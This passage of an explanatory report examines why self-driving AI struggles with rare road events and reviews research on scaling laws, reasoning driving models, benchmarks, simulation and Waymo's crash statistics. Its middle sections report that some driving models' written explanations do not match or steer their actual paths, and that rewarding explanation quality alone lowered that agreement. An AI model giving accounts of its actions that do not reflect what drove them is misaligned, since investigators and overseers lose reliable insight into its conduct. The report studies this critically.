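The network in this derivation is much simpler than one that drives a car, with a single hidden layer trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. Many developers instead use methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and could strengthen the effect of rare examples. The paper conjectures that noise would do even more damage in deep networks, but it reports no experiment that tests this.

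The noise may also fade during training. In the paper's solution, the hidden units that handle rare kinds of examples switch off for common ones, and a unit that is off receives no adjustment. So common examples can disturb those units only until they have specialised, but the derivation assumes that the disturbance continues throughout training.

A bigger limitation is that the analysis allows the correct answer for each rare kind of event to be chosen at random, so learning one kind cannot help with another. But on real roads, a network that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist may already have learned much of what it needs to stop for a fallen motorcyclist.

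Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite evidence from language models. They write that under the "Chinchilla law", error falls with the amount of data at an exponent below 0.1. This is a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The formula predicts a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded answers. With the fitted exponents listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it reads:

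loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. The exponent for data is 0.28, almost three times the paper's figure. An exponent below 0.1 comes from an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which fitted 0.095 for data.

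The Chinchilla figures are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempted replication, found that the published formula fits the reconstructed data poorly and got substantially different estimates. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refit the formula on another collection of text and got 0.35, even further from 0.1.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it a hundredfold |
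|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's theory, β = 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 10⁸ times |
| Mobileye's theory, β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10²⁰ times |
| Language models, 2020 fit | 0.095 | 1,500 times | 10²¹ times |
| Language models, 2022 fit (Chinchilla) | 0.28 | 12 times | 10⁷ times |
| Language models, 2023 refit | 0.35 | 7 times | 5 × 10⁵ times |

The 2020 and 2022 exponents are not directly comparable, because the 2020 formula has no floor. If the loss levels off, leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent too small. The 0.28 exponent describes only how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks.

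Loss is also different from a crash rate, and nobody can convert a hundredfold cut in loss into a number of crashes avoided. If a network can't predict whether the car ahead will turn left or right, its loss at that junction will be high, but this may not matter if the driverless car keeps its distance. The car may still hit a pedestrian when the loss is low, because the network was slightly wrong about where the person would step.

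The agreement between Mobileye's theory and the figure of 0.1 is also weak support. Mobileye gets 0.1 by setting β to 1.25, but gives no measurement of β for driving. Slow improvement in language models also has other explanations. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponents for two collections of text from how quickly the links between words weaken with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. Its formula matched the measured results with no adjustable parameters.

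Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. On the same day, it published a companion post that presents its own tool for finding and correcting rare failures as better than collecting ever more data. The main point still holds after the corrections. At an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold cut takes 14 million times as much data, far more than a fleet that has already driven billions of miles could collect.

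### What researchers have measured in driving

Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As the team used more computing power to train larger models on more data, the loss fell along a power law towards a floor.

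The models then controlled a car in 30-second simulations. In this kind of closed-loop test, the car's mistakes affect what happens next, whereas an open-loop test only compares a predicted path with the one a human took. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing power grew, which is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction.

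The team's computing budgets covered little more than a hundredfold range, which they caution is too narrow to establish a law for how well the models drive. Their failure count also includes cars that were too slow, so it is not a crash rate. They do not know what causes the floor. If it reflects real uncertainty about what people will do, no amount of data will remove it. They think it more likely comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene, all of which they could improve.

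For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the data shows ordinary driving, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to learn less common manoeuvres. The dataset covers 5.6 million miles, and a random sample of that size would probably not include an event that happens once in ten million miles.

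*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging closed-loop results. The Chinese team, some of whom worked at the carmaker Li Auto, used up to 4 million recorded demonstrations. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the predicted and the human path fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop simulation, the team found no power law. Safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

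The results suggest that once a car follows human paths closely, copying them more precisely makes little further difference to safety. However, the closed-loop test used only 100 scenes, and its conditions did not fully match those of the open-loop test. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that good open-loop results do not directly carry over to closed-loop driving, and that lane-keeping, lane changes and turns improve with data in very different ways. An average over all three could hide a manoeuvre that has stopped improving.

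Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the choice of data matters. They doubled the number of examples of two manoeuvres that the model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error on those manoeuvres fell by 10% to 17%. Doubling the entire dataset would cut the average error by about 12%, according to their fitted curve. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced the error on these manoeuvres about as much as millions of unselected ones might have. But the team already knew which manoeuvres to look for and had examples of them.

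*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained more than 200 models to generate driving video and found that repeated footage was about as useful as new footage. It also predicted the loss of a much larger model to within 3.6% before training it. This shows that video models improve predictably, but the study measured how well the models predict video, not how well they drive. Repeating footage also cannot add events that were never filmed.

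### The fallen motorcyclist

Training normally minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives very little weight to a rare failure. The post *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Suppose ten clips in a training set of 100 million show this, and the model's loss on each is 100 times the average. Together they make up about a thousandth of 1% of the total loss. Reducing the loss on the other clips by 0.1% would lower the total about a hundred times as much as learning to handle the fallen rider perfectly.

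A low crash rate can hide a mistake that a car repeats whenever it meets a particular rare event. Suppose car A makes a dangerous mistake at random once every 10 million miles. Car B makes one only when it meets a fallen motorcyclist, which also happens once every 10 million miles. Both cars make mistakes at the same average rate, but B will hit every fallen rider it meets, and so will every other car that runs the same software. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this a reproducible failure because it persists when the weather, the road or the rider's clothing changes.

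One proposal is to judge a system by its worst scenario. Engineers would average the loss over many variations of each scenario, such as a fallen rider by day, at night and in rain, and then look at the scenario with the highest average. Without this averaging, a single mislabelled image could look like the worst failure.

The worst-case score helps engineers find failures like car B's, which are easier to fix than random ones. It can't replace the average, because the number of people hurt depends on the average. A car that braked hard for anything lying in the road would score well in scenarios with fallen riders, but it would also stop for cardboard boxes and cause rear-end collisions. The worst-case score also covers only the scenarios that people have thought to include or a search has found.

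### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go by copying the drivers around it. Suppose the neighbouring cars also stop in 99 of every 100 clips of a driver stopping at a red light. A network could get nearly all of those clips right without learning to recognise a red light. It would fail when it was alone at the junction or when the other drivers ran the light.

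Recorded driving shows what a driver did but not why. A driver who slows for a child half hidden behind a van leaves much the same record as one who slows for a speed bump. If the network gets the speed right, training does little to teach it about the child.

As Zheng and colleagues added data, their models' scores for obeying traffic rules rose unsteadily. The models had to infer the rules from pictures and the paths that drivers took. The researchers partly blame "causal confusion", in which a model mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause.

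Shortcuts can affect perception as well. Koopman suggests that a system trained on data without yellow raincoats could learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign. In a 2018 slide, he gives an example of perception software failing to detect a person next to a light pole. The software may have learned to rely partly on the background, though the slide does not establish the cause.

Shortcuts might also explain some failures in common situations, such as Tesla's cars running red lights, but there is no public evidence that they did. Collecting more driving data of the same kind is an inefficient way to fix the problem, because most of the new clips contain the same misleading pattern. To find out whether a network responds to the traffic light or to nearby cars, engineers have to test it where those cars don't follow the light. A similar mismatch occurred on East Oltorf Street in Austin,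 where five drivers illegally passed a stopped school bus. A car that had learned to follow the traffic would have done the same.

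## Reasoning models, simulation and targeted training for rare events

When recorded driving contains too few examples of a rare event, developers can prepare a car for it by starting from a model that already has general knowledge from text and pictures, generating scenes the car has never encountered, or searching for the car's systematic mistakes and training it on many variations of each. Most of the encouraging results come from the companies that develop these methods, and few come from tests in which a model had to drive.

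### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow for the next few seconds. Many of these models write out a reason before giving the trajectory. Engineers usually start with a model trained on large amounts of text and pictures, then train it further on driving. They hope the initial training teaches it enough about situations such as a road worker directing traffic with a paddle that it needs fewer driving clips to learn to respond correctly.

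NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains in detail how one of these models works. In one test scene, the car approaches a junction where every driver has to stop. A black SUV is crossing from the left and a white vehicle from the right.

1. Two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply the last two seconds of images. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the numerical units in which a language model also handles pieces of words.
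2. The language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation. The car is stopping because of the stop sign, must give way to the SUV and the other vehicle, and will then go straight on.
3. A smaller network takes the images and the explanation as input. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
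4. A standard formula for vehicle motion converts those values into points on the road. In this scene, the resulting path lets the two vehicles that arrived first go through.

NVIDIA collected 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and labelled 700,000 video segments, each with a driving decision and its causes. The labels were limited to causes visible before the decision, because including later events would train the model to give reasons based on information it would not have when deciding. In a final stage, the model produced several answers for each scene. Training then reinforced the answers that had a sound explanation, a path that matched it, and no collisions or jerky movements.

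NVIDIA first tested the model open-loop, by comparing its predicted paths with a human driver's. In difficult scenes, the closest of six predictions was 0.87 metres from the human path on average over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without written reasoning. A version that wrote only short manoeuvre labels achieved about half of that improvement. Measuring only the closest of six predictions understates every version's error, since a car has to choose one path without knowing which is best.

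NVIDIA then tested the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions. In 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, the model left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for the version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. That is a difference of about one scenario, well within the margin of error, though NVIDIA reports it as a 25% reduction. The results also exclude any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images may be unreliable there. They may therefore omit some of the worst steering mistakes.

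NVIDIA also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. NVIDIA does not say how far the car drove, and even an unreliable car usually completes a short trip.

### Does the written reason affect the driving?

When a model generates an explanation that it is slowing for a pedestrian, it may have derived both the explanation and the braking from the camera images, without one affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, calls this risk "post-hoc rationalization".

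Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four models by editing their explanations (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). They kept the images the same, changed the explanation's meaning (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and measured how far the predicted path moved. To account for reactions to wording alone, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Two of the other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more to having the explanation deleted or replaced with filler than to a change in its meaning.

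A weak response to edited text can make a car safer. If the edited text is an instruction to move left but a lorry is there, the car should follow its cameras. But it also makes the text a poor guide to why the car moved as it did, which matters to an engineer or investigator trying to explain a crash.

Alpamayo-1.5's unedited explanations were also unreliable about direction. When they described a move to the left or right, the car's path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. This measure can count a small manoeuvre as a mismatch even when the explanation was correct, because a car that moves left around an obstacle and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started. AutoVLA's paths matched the direction in its explanations in 253 of 276 scenes, but changing the meaning of those explanations had moved the paths only slightly,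 so an explanation can match the path without having much influence on it.

When NVIDIA rewarded an early version of its model only for the quality of its explanations, an automated grader's score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 62% to 53%. Agreement rose to 85% once NVIDIA rewarded that as well.

Training a model to drive may also make it lose some general knowledge. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a street scene affect the car. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, while a parked car beside the road may have no effect. The best model, a general one from the same NVIDIA family as the model inside Alpamayo-1.5, answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo-1.5 itself scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. The difference between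 the two exaggerates any loss of understanding, because answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes, and a model trained to produce paths may be bad at multiple-choice questions.

Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths, but they tested only thirteen models, too few to rule out a moderate link. In a separate check on a single scene, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's explanation with contradictory ones left its path unchanged. Manalu's team, however, used hundreds of scenes and found a small effect.

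### Reasoning in training, and the delay on the road

On one of NVIDIA's powerful graphics processors, Alpamayo-R1 takes 29 milliseconds to produce a path without an explanation and 99 milliseconds with an explanation of about 40 tokens. A car doing 40 mph travels another 1.3 metres in the extra time. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for driving, which leaves almost no time for a longer explanation.

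A model may be able to learn from written reasoning without producing any while driving. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *nuReasoning*, using a dataset built by the University of California, Los Angeles, and Motional, a driverless-car developer. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of rare or difficult driving, each 20 seconds long. Motional selected the clips from 10,000 hours of human driving, according to *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026).

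A vision-language model first rated the difficulty of recorded clips, and people then checked the ones it had rated as very difficult. A clip qualified only if a strange object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. The labels describe where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and whether other actions would have been safe.

The team trained several versions of the same model, some with these labels and one with recorded paths alone. With all three types of label, the model's planning score rose from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, although it wrote no explanations during the test. Another version did write explanations and scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of a comparable version that wrote none. Writing them also increased the time per scene from 202 to 1,712 milliseconds. At 40 mph, a car travels about 27 metres in that extra second and a half.

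The labels seem to have helped the model learn what matters in a scene, and the benefit remained when the model no longer had to produce text. Omitting the text removes the delay but leaves engineers without the explanation they hoped to read.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Waymo's research includes EMMA, a 2024 model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA treats planning, finding objects and understanding the road as language tasks, so one model can do all three. In Waymo's commercial cars, a separate layer checks each path the current foundation model generates, so an error in the plan can be caught before it affects the steering.

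Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 clips from Waymo's driving logs for testing end-to-end models on rare events. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automated search marked 0.1% of the distance as rare and difficult, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The clips include flooded roads, people in uniform directing traffic and closures for roadworks.

For each clip, human raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10, and at least one had to score 6 or more. A model that predicts a path close to one of the three receives that path's score. At ordinary city speeds and above, "close" means within about a metre sideways and four metres lengthwise at three seconds, and the limits are wider at five seconds. Outside those limits the score falls rapidly, but never below 4.

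| Test | Scenes | Measure | Best result | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, open-loop | 4,021 clips | Match with paths that people rated, 4 to 10 | 7.99 | Waymo, for outside teams, using hidden ratings |
| Huang and colleagues, open-loop | 20,000 clips, 1,000 of them kept private for testing | Safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the human path, 0 to 100 | 73.1 | The team that built the dataset |
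| *Alpamayo-R1*, open-loop | NVIDIA's own difficult scenes | Distance from the human path, closest of six | 0.87 m | NVIDIA |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, closed-loop | 75 simulated scenarios | Share in which the car left the road | 11% | NVIDIA |

The best entry reported for Waymo's dataset, a model called Poutine, is at most two points behind the raters' favourite paths, which scored between 6 and 10. A model can score well despite serious mistakes because the minimum score is 4. If it matched a perfect path in two-thirds of the clips and turned the wrong way in the rest, it would score 8.0. A deviation within the one-metre tolerance can also be enough to hit a cyclist instead of passing one.

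Poutine writes out its reasoning, but this may not be why it won, since its developers also trained it to maximise the benchmark's own score. AutoVLA, which also writes explanations, scored 7.56, almost the same as the 7.54 of a small network with no language model. Waymo's only entry was a baseline, a stripped-down version of EMMA without written reasoning or past camera images, so the results are weak evidence of how well its robotaxis drive.

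Waymo's hidden ratings make the outside teams' scores more trustworthy than results a company measures itself. NVIDIA's open-loop gains are harder to check because its test data are internal, and no outside team appears to have reproduced them. However, outsiders have tested the later Alpamayo-1.5 on the Motional dataset, where it scored 50.5 without any training on that data. Three other published models that had been trained on it scored higher, between 55.7 and 59.1.

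A closer look at that score is more favourable to Alpamayo. The benchmark combines its parts like this:

score = collisions × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human path)

Alpamayo-1.5 was not trained on the dataset, but it scored 90 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, about the same as the three models that were. This is some evidence that its earlier training carries over to unfamiliar data. It lost most of its points because it often chose a different path from the human driver, scoring 34 for similarity while the others scored about 50.

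Three of the four tests in the table are open-loop. A model can do well on them by predicting a reasonable path from a good starting position, yet be unable to recover from its own small errors a few seconds later. A test that scores one path at a time also can't capture events like the San Francisco blackout, in which waiting cars blocked other cars.

### Generating scenes that the car has not met

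A simulator can start from a recorded drive, as AlpaSim does, and draw the same street from new viewpoints when the car takes a different path. Engineers can also use a world model, a network that learns from video to predict the next images after a given action. Repeating the prediction produces a drive that never happened. A generated drive can depart much further from the recordings than a reconstructed street can, but objects in it can also vanish or move impossibly.

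Developers can check realism in several ways, and a scene that passes one check may fail another. Manalu's team needed street images with a particular object removed, so it asked five people to rate the results of three editing programs. The raters judged each edited image alone, then compared it with the original. Average realism ratings ranged from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5. The team also rejected images with leftover clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights, because a driving model might react to them.

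Movement in simulated scenes has to be checked separately. When Chembu's team generated paths for imagined situations, it tested whether each one hit anything or left the road, and discarded 177 of 1,177. The most direct test of a simulation is to run the same driving software on a real recording and a simulated copy. If the software brakes in one and not in the other, the copy is missing something that affects the software's driving, even if people find the copy convincing.

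Other road users are harder to simulate realistically. In AlpaSim they repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, even when a real driver would have braked for it or a real pedestrian would have stepped back. Engineers therefore cannot use such a simulator to judge whether a car handles negotiation at a junction well.

A person or program also has to decide what a simulator should contain. Engineers can ask for a closed lane at night, in rain, with half the cones knocked over. But if they have never thought of a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, varying the cones won't produce one. Generating scenes at random doesn't solve this, because a world model learns what is likely from recorded driving, where such events are missing or very rare.

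Random variation can still produce dangerous combinations of familiar things that no engineer would have listed, but the simulator must also detect when the car makes a mistake. A collision is easy to detect automatically, whereas driving past an officer who has signalled "stop" will count as a successful trip unless someone has programmed the scoring software to treat the signal as still in force.

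### Meteor and the search for repeated mistakes

Mobileye's approach starts with mistakes its software already makes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the method scenario boosting, and an AI agent called Meteor carries it out. Its objective is to minimise the worst-case score:

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with each example (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is a type of scene that the agent can describe in words, and G(s) supplies many variations of it, each with an input x, such as an image, and a correct answer y. The network f has adjustable weights θ, ℓ measures its error on one example, and E averages that error over the variations. Meteor searches for the type of scene with the highest average error, training adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and the process repeats. This gives rare scenes much more influence on the weights than they have in ordinary training.

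In Mobileye's example, the agent examined cases where the network had failed to detect people and suggested that the network might need to see a head, torso and legs. The agent then searched an index of millions of hours of driving with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and ran the network on the clips it found. If the error on these clips is much higher than average, Meteor treats the weakness as real and adds them to the training data. If the same mistake does not recur, Meteor treats the original failure as a one-off.

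For weaknesses with too few real examples, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a second tool, Genario, which generates synthetic video of the failure and varies the weather, lighting and position of obstacles. The post includes no measurements of how realistic these videos are.

How much Meteor helps depends on how broadly it defines each weakness. "People whose bodies are partly hidden" covers pedestrians in bulky coats, behind car bonnets and in crowds, so one round of training could prevent many different failures. Waymo did a similar but much narrower search by hand in its session with seven school buses in an Austin car park. If most rare events have little in common, though, even an automated search will have to work through a very long list of them.

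Meteor can also miss failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that the agent can name, so the agent may miss a weakness caused by a pattern of light and texture that has no obvious description. The agent looks for failures in the training data, where it can compare the network's output with a correct answer, so it will not find mistakes in kinds of events that Mobileye has never recorded or generated. Mobileye says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, which the company considers essentially unrepeatable.

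Neither of Mobileye's posts gives failure rates before and after retraining, so there is no public measurement of how well Meteor works. The best indirect evidence for it is the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which extra training examples of two manoeuvres the model handled poorly reduced its errors on them, although that test was open-loop.

Mobileye's worked example is detecting people. This task has a clear correct answer, because a program that generates a pedestrian also sets the pedestrian's position. But several of Waymo's failures, such as the one in floodwater, happened after the software had detected the hazard. To train on generated versions of those scenes, engineers would first have to specify what the car should do.

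## How safe driverless cars are despite these failures

Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, even though they have passed stopped school buses, entered closed lanes and driven into floodwater. Insurers and outside researchers have found similar results. But the evidence covers only one company's cars on city streets, and those cars have not driven enough miles to compare death rates reliably.

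### Waymo's figures

In September 2026, Waymo updated its public crash record to cover 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles driven with no human driver or specialist in the car. The record runs to the end of June and includes Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Expected at human rates | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
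| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals, calculated from the counts, include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human figures, so they are somewhat too narrow.

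Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. These rates cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. When it compares crashes that caused any injury, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police.

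Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Counting each collision once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are, because their mileage includes both cars.

Collisions with other vehicles at junctions account for almost half of the difference between Waymo's expected and actual injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 such collisions, compared with an expected 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

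The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Its lead author, Kris Kusano, oversees safety data research at Waymo. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 96% fewer junction crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures.

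Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also drove many more miles in 2025. The newspaper found that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. That drop is partly misleading because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025.

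### Checks by outside researchers and insurers

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, used a different method to reach its figure of 68% fewer crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Because human drivers don't report many minor crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this test or might have. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

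| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

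A rate of 1 would match human drivers. The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse.

The study is a preprint, relies on Waymo's mileage and depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. A rough check suggests that this judgement did not create the result. Counting every crash in which the federal file noted police involvement would have given about 180 crashes instead of 159.

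In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and can therefore include every company. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two happen equally often. Driverless cars could also produce this ratio by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them, but data from Teoh and colleagues suggest that other vehicles rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end cars driven by humans.

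The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for San Francisco. Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area, or about 1.9 after allowing for unreported crashes. Waymo's figure is probably much higher because the company gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. That weighting is reasonable, but if the San Francisco rate were 1.9, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

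The same choice affects one of Waymo's public claims. In a September post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It got this number by assuming one injured person for each of 841 avoided crashes. Nearly 60% of those crashes come from the San Francisco comparison, and using the lower human rate there would reduce the total to about 440.

Insurance claims are useful because they do not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and safety features explain little of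 the difference.

Empty cars explain more of Waymo's lower injury rate. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. However, it cannot explain why Waymo's cars crash less often, and it doesn't lower the count of crashes with airbag deployments, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

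A taxi service's crash rate also looks lower when it includes miles driven without a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would be double the published rate, but still 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

A car that has never been in a fatal crash may not have driven far enough for one to be likely. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is about e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a fatal crash, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N.

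Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They based this on the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

Waymo had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, but its cars had been in two fatal crashes. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's areas. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo had driven.

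If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance. The record is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. A third fatal crash followed in Dallas in August 2026. With three fatal crashes, Waymo would need to reach a total of about 350 million miles without a fourth to meet the 5% threshold.

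### Three fatal crashes

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three, according to the Los Angeles Times. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first to 19 January 2025, when a crash in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person and a pet.

In the second, on 14 September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, an empty Waymo was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist and drove away, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). According to the federal report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo remained where it stopped until a tow truck removed it several hours later.

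The Dallas crash closely resembled the one that ended Cruise's service. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that a pedestrian stepped into the road on the opposite side from an approaching Waymo. The Waymo, travelling at about 24 mph, detected him about 150 feet ahead and began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV then hit him at about 35 mph and threw him about 30 feet, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. It stopped immediately, but he later died in hospital.

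Waymo itself reported the speeds and distances for its car. If they are right, the car handled the situation much better than Cruise's robotaxi, which hit the woman at 18.6 mph and then drove on with her underneath. The Waymo slowed because a person was in the road. That also reduced the danger when another driver threw a man into its lane, an event that the car did not need to predict and that its software may never have encountered.

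Even if Waymo's cars caused none of these deaths, that alone would not show that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. If they caused no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper bound on their rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. Human drivers don't cause every fatal crash they are in either, and if they caused half, their rate would also be about 1.1.

There are so few serious injuries that a few new crashes could noticeably change the count. In July 2026, after the latest data ended, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Waymo's measure includes such crashes even when another driver causes them.

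### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

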